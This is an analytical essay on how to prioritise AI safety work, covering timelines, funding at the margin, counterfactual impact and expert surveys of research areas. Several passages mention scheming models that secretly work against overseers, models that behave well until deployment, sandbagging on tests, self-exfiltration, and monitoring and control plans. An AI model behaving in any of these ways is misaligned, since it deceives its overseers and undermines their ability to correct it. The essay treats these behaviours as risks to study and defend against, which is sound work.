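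Log-odds can also rank gambles differently from probability. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%, and a risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.1%. The plan raises the overall chance of survival to just over 5%, but it lowers the average log-odds from about −3.9 to −4.6. Someone who took the goal of maximising average dignity literally would therefore reject a plan that makes survival more likely. Log-odds work well for recording progress, but probability is a better guide for choosing between gambles.

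The name also put some people off. A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the goal of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but its author found the "dignity" framing "demotivating and depressing". (In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win.)

### Does most safety work avoid the hard part?

Yudkowsky argues that most safety work avoids the problem that will decide the outcome. He contrasts "the hard scary real problems" with "easy irrelevant fake problems" on which people can appear to make progress. One of the hard problems, in his view, is that training an AI system to appear friendly doesn't give it friendly motives that will last once it becomes far more capable. If he is right, making today's chatbots politer or harder to misuse doesn't reduce the main danger.

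An argument that work would move the needle has to consider the total risk, because incremental work on separate safeguards can look thorough and still leave nearly all of that risk in place. In the example of the five safeguards, any one was sufficient and each was 80% likely to work, so the combined chance of failure was only 0.032%. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all five at once, such as the model recognising every test and behaving well until deployment, the chance of success drops to about 95%. Improving one safeguard from 80% to 90% would then add about 0.015 percentage points, while removing the shared flaw would add about 5.

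Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, has moved away from this view. Five years earlier, he thought that solving misalignment would take brilliant, fundamental insights. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably deal with most of the problem. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right, someone who makes one of the 40 easier to adopt is doing important work, even if the result looks trivial as research.

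*Reshaping the AI Industry* gives another reason to value incremental work. Most recent progress in AI came from tinkering, so even a solution with deep mathematical foundations may reach real systems as a set of awkward fixes that engineers have to adjust for each model. The field would then need people who are good at making such fixes and companies that are used to applying them.

The same essay recommends a varied portfolio because nobody knows in advance which bottleneck will be easiest to control, and because success in one area can help in others. Public pressure on AI companies, for example, could make safety research more attractive to their staff. Diminishing returns are another reason to spread people out. But projects can also hinder each other, and the author warns that campaigning for laws could make AI researchers less willing to listen to friendly appeals.

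Yudkowsky himself sees some value in incremental work. He thinks Chris Olah's interpretability research slightly improves the world's odds. He is harsher about schemes that supporters admit probably won't work but defend by saying "we have to bet on it working", because otherwise everyone dies anyway. People rarely make just one convenient assumption of this kind. If a plan needs four, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, its chance of success is at most 0.16%. He also thinks such schemes take people and money away from efforts that could exploit unexpected luck.

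The hard-part argument is a good reason to keep some researchers working on flaws that could defeat every safeguard at once. It would justify moving everyone to that work only if such flaws accounted for nearly all the risk and researchers had some way of making progress on them. Yudkowsky is confident that the flaws do account for nearly all the risk, but he also says that MIRI tried to solve the alignment problem and failed.

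### Would it have happened anyway?

A project can reduce risk a great deal and still have little counterfactual impact. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the EA Forum, one reader asked whether the safety movement had "really move[d] the dial" on interpretability, since companies have commercial reasons to understand their own models. Another reader offered a comparison of citation counts for recent papers with AI companies' safety ratings. That comparison might show whether companies with better ratings produce more influential research, but not how much they would have produced without the movement.

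Someone else might also have done the same work, but later. If an outsider develops a technique two years before a company would have, the outsider adds two years of use. That could be decisive if a dangerous system appears within those two years, but nearly worthless if one appears in ten years.

The usual estimate of how much good someone adds by taking a job is too low when the runner-up does other useful work instead. Suppose one candidate would do 10 units of good in a safety job and the runner-up would do 8. The better candidate seems to add only 2, but that assumes the runner-up does no good elsewhere. If the runner-up takes a different safety job that nobody else would have filled, and does 5 units of good there, the better candidate adds 7. Both figures leave out the good the better candidate would have done in another career.

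People can also overestimate how much others are already doing. CeSIA's head reports that when senior people said an institution was "already covered", this sometimes meant only that one person had given one talk there in 2023. Before dropping a project because someone else would do it, it helps to ask who specifically that would be.

### Could it make things worse?

Some work would move the needle, but it is unclear whether it would reduce risk or increase it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers which activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. These questions should be asked together because the projects with the most influence over AI can also do the most harm.

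Safety research can speed up AI development by making AI more useful, as critics believe learning from human feedback did. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts, recommended research that adds nothing to AI's capabilities. In response, the essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* favours comparing a project with what its researchers would otherwise be doing. By that measure, the same project can help or harm depending on whom it recruits. If an engineer who works full-time on making AI more capable moves to a project that does so at 90% of the old rate and also improves safety, capabilities advance more slowly and safety benefits. But a physicist who leaves a university to join that project speeds AI up.

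The author also argues that the safety field is so small that anything it adds to capabilities would be "a rounding error" next to the industry's own progress. That is probably true of most papers. The argument is much less convincing for a technique that turns an unreliable model into a product people will pay for, because the whole industry can copy the technique.

False comfort is harder to see. Suppose a company's new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. With no way to test it, nervous managers would release it half the time, so the chance of a dangerous release is 5%. Researchers then supply a test that catches 40% of dangerous models, and the managers release anything that passes. The chance of a dangerous release rises to 6%. The test works as described, but it has to catch at least half of dangerous models before it makes anyone safer. (These numbers are invented, and managers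 who would have released the model regardless make any working test an improvement.)

Advocacy can also backfire. The researcher Richard Ngo worries that when advocates raise awareness without concrete proposals, people respond by racing or by founding new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that hasty regulation would lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head answers Ngo by pointing to specific proposals that are ready for use, which is a fair reply. The answer to Ball is that if the chance of a takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than bad rules. But high risk also makes a mistaken policy more harmful, so high risk alone doesn't show that a particular law would help.

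### Why not think only about the next dollar?

Even when everyone agrees that a project helps, judging it only by what the next dollar would do can be a mistake. *Thinking at the margin*, an entry on the EA Forum, recommends this approach because of diminishing returns. But returns can also increase, for example when five safeguards must all work, each starts with a 20% chance of working, and people raise those chances to 90% one safeguard at a time.

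| Safeguards improved | Chance of success | Added by the latest one (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | – |
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 13.1% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 45.9 |

The first group seems to have achieved almost nothing and the last to have saved the world, though they did equally good work. If every funder refused to pay for an improvement of 0.11 points, nobody would reach the last step. A funder who can pay for all five, or who has good reason to expect others to pay for the rest, should judge the set as a whole.

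Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender in three rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he advises donors not to "think purely on the margin", mainly because of how charities will respond. Suppose two charities each have an essential programme worth 10 units of good and an optional one worth 2, but each has only enough money for one programme. The prudent charity pays for the essential programme and asks donors to fund the optional one. The reckless charity pays for the optional programme and announces that the essential one is about to close. A donor who asks only what the next grant would buy will choose the reckless charity, and other charities will learn to do the same as it did.

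His 2024 edition already contained this warning. In 2025 he added that a donor who insists on being the funder of last resort, giving only when a key project would otherwise be in trouble, is "defecting" against other donors. If two donors each wait for the other to pay, a project they both value can collapse. Counterfactual impact is a poor way to divide the credit here too. Each donor gets credit for the project's full value if it needed both of them, and no credit if either would have funded it alone.

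Mowshowitz also wants donors to reward exceptional past work with more than the expected value of the next project would justify, and to stop making trusted people prove their cost-effectiveness every year. He doesn't mind modest overfunding because it frees people from constant fundraising. These are reasonable aims, but they make it easier for an organisation to keep getting funded on its reputation. He has experienced the benefits himself, since anonymous donors support his writing with almost no conditions.

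He advises donors to look beyond the margin, but he still considers it. He leaves organisations off his list when he thinks they would make poor use of extra money, and he encourages donors to support good people whom larger funders have overlooked. In SFF's process, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), each recommender specifies a marginal utility function for every application, which describes how much good further money would do at each level of funding. Recommenders who know about increasing returns can include them in the function, but it won't show that a charity put its best programme at risk to attract the grant.

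### When to turn down a small contribution

Rejecting a small contribution is sound when the same people or money could do more good elsewhere. That comparison has to include what each project costs. Suppose a $20,000 project would avert half a microdoom and a $20 million project would avert 100. The large project does 200 times as much good, but the small one does five times as much per dollar. A grantmaker might still choose the large one if investigating either would take a week and time were scarcer than money, which is plausible in a field with only 30 to 60 grantmakers.

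Saying no is also reasonable when the work depends on something nobody will supply, such as a company willing to act on a test result, or when someone else would do the work equally well and soon enough. When the likely harm is close to the likely benefit, a small trial can be better than refusing, as long as the trial can't do lasting damage.

The argument discards useful work when it compares one project with the whole problem instead of with the next best use of the same resources. A mathematician who would make a poor lobbyist helps no one by giving up useful research, even if lobbying matters more. The argument also fails when other people are improving the remaining safeguards, or when nobody knows which safeguard is the weakest. A funder who rejects the $20,000 project because nothing that small could change humanity's prospects would have to reject a thousand others like it. Those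 thousand projects would cost the same as the $20 million one and, if their effects added up, avert five times as much risk.

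## How does the time left change what is worth doing?

Some safety work takes years to pay off, and nobody knows how many years are left. People in the field use "timelines" to mean their beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability. Two people who agree about everything else may disagree about whether a project is worth doing because one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2045.

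Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers which kinds of work should come first. Ord's main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might learn afterwards that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

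Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. If a field is training the wrong specialists, it produces more of them each year until it changes course. People who learn a useful skill sooner can use it for longer. Recruits can recruit others, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building the movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended a decade with more emphasis on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, followed by more research on specific dangers.

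He did see reasons to start some research early. Some results depend on earlier ones, so ten people can't always do in one year what one person could do in ten. Early research can also show whether a danger is credible, and it gives a movement a shared focus. One commenter warned that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

Ord's advice relied on a survey suggesting that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, is 2038. By his original schedule, the decade of preparation is over. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can test safety methods on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

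### Preparing for more than one arrival date

Ord's argument treats the date as roughly known. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how to divide effort when it isn't. He compared work that would help if AI with roughly human-level general intelligence arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. Assuming logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on an early arrival, relative to a late one, is the product of three ratios:

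- how likely an early arrival is, compared with a late one
- how well today's work would fit the problem people eventually face, early compared with late
- how much total work the problem will receive before the deadline, late compared with early

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. They thought an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as a late one, but by their estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have had time to do any.

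This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't lead to more work later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, it does. If today's effort raises the total by 1% and the field grows exponentially, the total will still be 1% higher at any later date. The deadline then doesn't matter, and the third ratio becomes the ratio of work already done on each problem, which had a median of 3. The second ratio drops out, leaving 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on a late arrival is worth more.

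Only five people estimated most of the ratios, and they disagreed widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case should be ignored and that there was a weak argument for more work on an early arrival.

### When should a slow project give way to a quick one?

Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within three years. A quick project is worth 1 whether AGI arrives early or late. A five-year project is worth 3, but only if AGI comes later. (The example ignores an arrival in the fourth or fifth year, which would also ruin the slow project.) The slow project has an expected value of 3(1 − p), so the two break even when

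3(1 − p) = 1, or p = 2/3

Now suppose effort counts double in the early world, so that the quick project is worth 2 there. Its expected value becomes 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, and the projects break even when

3(1 − p) = 1 + p, or p = 1/2

Someone who thinks an early arrival is 60% likely should choose the slow project in the first case and the quick one in the second. If effort counts k times as much when arrival is early, the two projects break even when the probability of early arrival is 2 ÷ (k + 2). At a probability of 25%, the quick project is better only if k is more than 6.

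The multiplier k represents leverage, or how much more difference the same effort makes in one scenario than in another. One argument for high leverage under short timelines is that if AGI comes soon, few people will have had time to act, so each of them matters more. Trevor Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what? A proposal*, takes a second argument from Ryan Greenblatt, that people planning for the next few years can target their work more precisely because they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved. AGI may also be more dangerous if it arrives early, which leaves more risk to remove.

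One argument against focusing on an early arrival of advanced AI is that a later arrival allows more total work. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. But growth also makes each contribution a smaller part of the whole. Under logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel if your contribution grows exactly as fast as the field. Training researchers who train others might grow that fast, but patching a flaw in one current model won't grow at all.

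Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would be better. Its two authors each estimated how good that future would be if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One's estimate was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other's was 54% higher. If both dates were equally likely, a person would therefore need to remove roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world to justify focusing on 2027. Both authors think that experienced people who can start immediately may well manage that, but that funders should plan for something closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, plan for 2045.

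They also admit that they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The distinction between people and money is more convincing than the percentages, because experienced researchers can change projects quickly, but training a thousand more would take over a year even with a billion dollars.

### A master's degree as a test

Levin applies these ideas to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then make them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036. If the calculation uses a single date, such as the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

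He prefers to spread the calculation over the years when people will make the most important decisions about AI, both before and after AGI. The first column of figures below is roughly Greenblatt's view of when those decisions will fall. In the second, Levin counts effort before 2029 three times as heavily and effort after 2036 a third as heavily, then rescales the total to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
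|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

On the unadjusted figures, the student gives up 15 points by studying and gains 18 (40% of the next 45), so doing the degree is better. After the adjustment, the student gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so skipping it is much better.

Levin says his multipliers may be "totally wrong", since he adapted them from answers to a different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving. But even if effort before 2029 counts only 1.2 times as much as effort in the following eight years, taking the degree is worth no more than skipping it. Nobody has measured leverage accurately enough to distinguish 1.2 from 1, so a student with a strong personal reason for or against the degree could reasonably decide on that basis.

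### What people plan to do if AGI comes soon

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research published *What's the short timeline plan?*. He imagined an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his safety plan as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He thought AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at such a company by 2027. He assumed there would be no major breakthrough in alignment and no major treaty between governments.

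His plan has two minimum goals. The company must protect its models from theft, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it). The company could then use that system to do perhaps a century of human safety research in under a year, before building anything more powerful.

Those goals determine what he puts first. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he wants companies to keep that reasoning readable and honest even if it doubles the cost of ordinary use. Other programs would monitor the reasoning and the model's actions. If models stop producing readable reasoning, he would rely mainly on control methods that work without it. The first layer also includes better tests, better security and a deeper understanding of scheming. He puts fundamental work on interpretability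 in the second layer because he considers relying on it to succeed within two or three years "too risky of a bet".

In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader objected that the plan leaves governments out. A different plan for the same dates would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities for officials, emergency procedures, and draft proposals ready for a sudden rise in political concern. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a much more ambitious alternative in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips and keep them all in data centres that both can inspect. A forecast of AGI by 2027 is not enough to choose between these plans. Hobbhahn's priorities depend at least as much on his assumption that nobody will stop racing as on his date for AGI.

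### Speeding up protective AI

The other strategy popular with people who expect rapid progress is to make AI useful for safety sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends accelerating three kinds of application. The first, which includes forecasting systems, would help people see problems coming. The second would help rivals cooperate, for example by checking whether a country is obeying a treaty. The third would target particular dangers, for example by detecting new pandemic viruses or automating alignment research.

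Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so extra work may bring them forward by only weeks or months. Forethought argues that this can be enough if it means a defence arrives before the dangerous ability it counters rather than after. Suppose the defence is equally likely to arrive at any point from a year before the danger to a year after it. Bringing it forward by two months then gives a one-in-twelve chance of reversing the order. If the defence still comes second, the dangerous period is two months shorter.

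People can speed up a tool's development by collecting the data a model needs to learn the task, writing tests that show whether it does the task well, or persuading companies to give the work computing power. Good data is more likely than software built around one model to remain useful when the technology changes, which Forethought's appendices give as a reason to prefer data. An organisation can start on any of this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability often requires several rivals to agree.

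Forethought concluded that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should focus on this immediately, rising to more than half once the tools become important. That would be 330 of the 1,100 AI safety workers counted in 2025, plus others in the wider existential-risk field. The article doesn't show how it calculated the figure, and its arguments for moving some people into a neglected area would support 10% almost as well. The number still influenced people. In *Expanding EA's AI builder community*, someone who had read the article several times describes being struck by the "unassuming brazenness" of the 30% claim shortly before meeting one of the article's authors.

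The tools also carry risks. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group take power. Automating safety research requires people to trust the model doing it. A scheming model could produce work that only looks helpful, and checking a century's worth of results in a year would be hard even if the model were honest. Anyone relying on automation therefore has good reason to work now on ways to detect scheming and check research, because those methods have to exist before models take over the research.

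### Do training and basic theory still pay?

The possibility that AGI may come in five years is a weak reason to close a short training programme, because newcomers can make up for the time spent training them well before then. Suppose a mentor gives up three months to train a newcomer, who needs a year to become useful and then does half as much work as the mentor would. The newcomer has made up for the mentor's lost time after 18 months. After three years, the newcomer has done a year's worth of the mentor's work, four times what the mentor gave up. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the good the newcomer would have done elsewhere. A five-year timeline is a much stronger reason not to recruit 15-year-olds. Forethought likewise thinks outreach to school and university students is worth much less if full automation of AI research comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035.

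Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He estimates that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for how soon transformative AI might arrive.

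Basic theory is harder to defend this way, because it can take decades and may produce nothing useful along the way. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends it on different grounds, arguing that even a very incomplete line of theory could be given to a capable AI system to continue. Without that starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

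That is a good argument for writing unfinished ideas down clearly. It doesn't show that another year of theory is more useful than another year of monitoring or policy work, and a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. The argument may also appeal most to people who already wanted to do theory. It would justify having a small number of theorists who make their work easy for others to continue. Hobbhahn raises the similar possibility that empirical researchers might spend their time writing 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out.

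### Should donors give now or later?

A donor who waits can invest the money and learn more about what works. Ord expected ordinary investments to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. At 3% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $1.43 million by 2038. But 2038 is also his median date for transformative AI, so there is an even chance that the money would come too late. The expected value of waiting is therefore about $0.71 million, and better knowledge would have to make each dollar about 1.4 times as useful for waiting to match giving now. The gain would have to be larger if money can make more difference in scenarios where AI arrives early. If it is as hard to foresee which work will be useful as Ord described in 2014, waiting would easily provide a large enough gain.

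Donors can, however, keep money in reserve and spend it when they see AGI approaching rather than on a fixed date, as long as there is something worth funding at short notice. Forethought doubts there would be enough. In a 2027 scenario, it expects safety donors to be fairly rich from their investments in AI companies, but to find too few trained people and organisations able to use tens of billions of dollars. Longer timelines may bring better opportunities, including a period when donors can pay for thousands of trustworthy AI systems to do research as easily as for one.

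Giving now and giving later can therefore support each other. Money spent today on training, new organisations and data makes later money easier to spend well. A donor who expects to have much more to give in five years has a particularly strong reason to fund that preparation now, while a donor with a small, steady income has less reason to save money to give later.

### When a whole field follows one forecast

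The break-even calculation works for one person, whose choice hardly changes the returns for anyone else, but it is a bad guide for a whole field. If everyone used the version with a threshold of 1/2, a change in the forecast from 49% to 51% would move every worker from slow projects to quick ones.

With logarithmic returns, a field does better by dividing its people. Let x be the share working on an early arrival. If success is equally valuable in either world, the field should choose x to maximise

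p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

The best share of people to put on preparing for an early arrival equals the probability of one (x = p), so if that probability is 25%, a quarter of the people should work on it. If later recruits will do as much work on a late arrival as the entire present workforce could, the best share doubles to half. This is Cotton-Barratt's argument in another form. Raising the forecast from 25% to 30% should then move ten people in a hundred to work on an early arrival.

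Planning around one named year also hurts credibility. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an AI company starts a runaway process of self-improvement in 2027. That year was the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when the team began writing, and a co-author said in the comments on *Broad timelines* that changing the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo's more recent forecast, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, has a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord expects many people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the warnings were false. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger in 2015, but thought the field could guard against it.

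The value of some work depends much less on how much time is left. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a strong intervention shouldn't need revising after every new forecast. That is persuasive for a campaign that would be useful in 2028 or 2038, but it applies less well to someone choosing between a doctorate and a job.

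People who follow the field disagree about whether it currently leans toward short or long timelines. Ord suspects it has gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and may be betting on one. A commenter replied that too few people work on slowing AI down, and that research on problems other than alignment usually assumes long timelines. Levin isn't sure the current balance is far wrong. The 2025 headcount can't settle this because it sorts people by the kind of work they do, not by the arrival date they are planning for.

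## Which research areas do experts rank highest, and why do they disagree?

Cost-effectiveness models and timelines don't help much when a funder has to choose between better tests for deception and better security for a data centre. The obvious alternative is to ask the people who do the research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to score 105 areas of technical safety and security research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them answered, which is 10.3% (the paper prints 10.6%). They scored only the areas they felt able to judge, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), on two statements:

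- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25. Tractability here means what extra money would achieve given what people already spend, so it accounts for neglectedness. Promise is therefore a rough proxy for marginal value.

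| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
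| Monitoring agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm rather than removing its cause. The mathematical theory of how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom.

### How much can the ranking bear?

The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all of them 5. A fourth rating of "neutral" would have lowered its average to 4.5 and tied it for fourth, while a "disagree" would have tied it for eighth. The order of the top five is therefore mostly noise. The sixth-place ranking is better supported because sixteen people rated that area and largely agreed. That area is the search for hidden abilities, including cases where a model deliberately does badly on a test ("sandbagging").

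Respondents were also judging their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had led papers typical of each area, and asked them to stick to what they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This is a weak signal for funders because few people spend years on a subject they consider unimportant or hopeless, although O'Brien and colleagues call it a strong one. Still, respondents didn't always praise their own fields. All three who rated research on the geometry of neural-network training had chosen the theory of deep learning as a subject they knew, and they gave the geometry research an average of 2 for importance.

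The definition of harm makes the ranking a poor guide to existential risk. A method that would prevent accidents that kill 200 people can get the same score of 5 as one that would prevent extinction. Someone who thinks one area matters a thousand times as much as another can do no more than give the first a 5 and the second a 1.

Another 29 areas have no score because fewer than three people answered one of the questions about them. They include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. 80,000 Hours puts AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems, but the survey doesn't show how highly experts rate research to prevent them. A funder should treat these areas as unscored rather than low-scoring. The survey also excluded governance research, and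 respondents suggested 16 technical directions that it hadn't listed.

### Important areas that $10 million won't fix

Some areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. The largest gap was for access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need in order to copy the model). Access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain for hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00, and preventing a model from copying itself off its developer's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75.

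Most of the large gaps are in security, but a few are in work on understanding or supervising models. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when it might not report it honestly, scored 4.25 and 3.25. Understanding how language models reason scored 5.00 and 3.50, the third-largest gap, and came 12th on the list of promising areas. O'Brien and colleagues say their top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but this area and one other don't meet that condition.

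The budget and deadline lower the scores of projects that need a lot of money before they produce anything. Suppose $10 million would solve a tenth of one problem, while $100 million would completely solve another but any smaller sum would achieve nothing. Both offer the same return per dollar, but a respondent who followed the definition would give the second a tractability score of 1. If every funder used the ranking, nobody would raise the $100 million.

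A low tractability score can also reflect obstacles other than a lack of money. An outside researcher can design a better system for controlling access to model weights, but only the company that holds the weights can install it. In other areas, nobody may know how to solve the problem. A large funder could help if money is short, and a regulator could help if a company has to act, but a problem nobody knows how to solve needs a new idea. The scores don't distinguish between these cases. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of two to five years with budgets above $10 million, which would help only if money and time are the obstacles.

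### Where the respondents disagreed

An appendix to the paper lists the areas whose ratings had the greatest variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If people chose at random from 1 to 5, the expected variance would be 2. Building AI systems whose safety people can prove mathematically had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, among 12 raters. The raters seem to have split into those who think the approach could work and those who think it won't. Mapping the features and circuits inside a neural network came next, with variances of 2.95 for importance and 2.17 for tractability, although only six or seven people rated it. Data-centre security was third.

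The five areas with the least disagreement were all in the top 15, partly because ratings can vary less when their average is near the top of the scale. An average of 4.5 limits the variance to about 1.75, whereas an average of 3.3 allows nearly 4. But the variances for those five areas were all below 0.6, so the experts really did agree about them.

Interpretability includes kinds of work that experts rank differently. In the survey, mapping features and circuits ranked 60th, while checking that interpretability methods work and applying them, treated as a single area, ranked 13th with little disagreement.

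### Critch's scores in 2020

Five years before the survey, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had given essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. Helpfulness meant how much new results in an area would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction, whoever used them. Educational value meant how much someone worried about that danger would learn from the work. Neglect meant how far technical progress fell short of what he thought people needed.

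| Research area (scores out of 10) | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
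| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

(Agent foundations is the theory of what it means to make decisions and pursue goals. Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.)

Critch gave robustness and preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) 1 out of 10 each for helpfulness, though both were popular subjects in AI safety. He expected companies to fund this work anyway, because they need reliable systems in order to sell them and can use knowledge of people's preferences to sell products and advertising. He therefore thought extra progress would mostly bring AI into use sooner. He applied the same argument to alignment in general, since a faster rollout would leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

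Critch gave his high scores to research that could help the public control AI companies. If a government asks for AI systems that are fair or accountable, a company can reply that nobody knows how to build them. That excuse becomes harder to use once computer scientists have published a method. Critch considered publishing such methods the most important contribution computer scientists could make to preventing an existential catastrophe.

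In the comments, one reader questioned the claim that robustness research mainly speeds up the release of AI systems. The reader suggested that if companies weigh reliability against other things, such as speed, better methods should make the systems they release more reliable. Critch replied that reliability outweighs the other considerations, so better methods mostly lead companies to release sooner.

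The answer depends on whether companies wait for a fixed standard or work to a fixed date. Suppose a company won't release a system until it works 99% of the time. Better methods might bring the launch forward from 2030 to 2028, but the system would be no more reliable at launch. If the company will launch in 2028 regardless, because a competitor is about to, the same research makes the product safer. Critch's low score is therefore least convincing when companies are racing, which is when many people in the field are most worried.

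Another reader argued that even on his own theory, preference learning and robustness should both have scored well. If a law forbade AI systems from making people think they are human, someone would have to turn that rule into a training signal, which is close to preference learning. They would then have to make sure the model still followed the rule in situations it didn't meet during training, which is robustness. This objection would justify raising both scores, although the work would help most if researchers had a particular public demand in mind.

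Readers also defended alignment as a direct way to reduce risk. If developers could control what their systems are trying to do, fewer powerful systems would pursue things nobody wants. One reader doubted that public demands for accountability are always good, because established companies can influence regulators to write rules that shut out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

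Every area in the 2025 survey's category on interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30. This fits Critch's warning that alignment research paid too little attention to such interactions. He still gave a low score to training several agents together, because he thought companies would mainly use it to deploy fleets of agents. His high score for accountability can't be checked against the survey, because too few people rated that category.

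### What interviews and consensus documents produce

FAR AI, a research organisation, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. When asked which work would reduce existential risk most, they were most enthusiastic about interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. They could name governance because they weren't limited to a list of technical subjects. Interviews also record people's reasons for favouring an area, which numerical scores don't.

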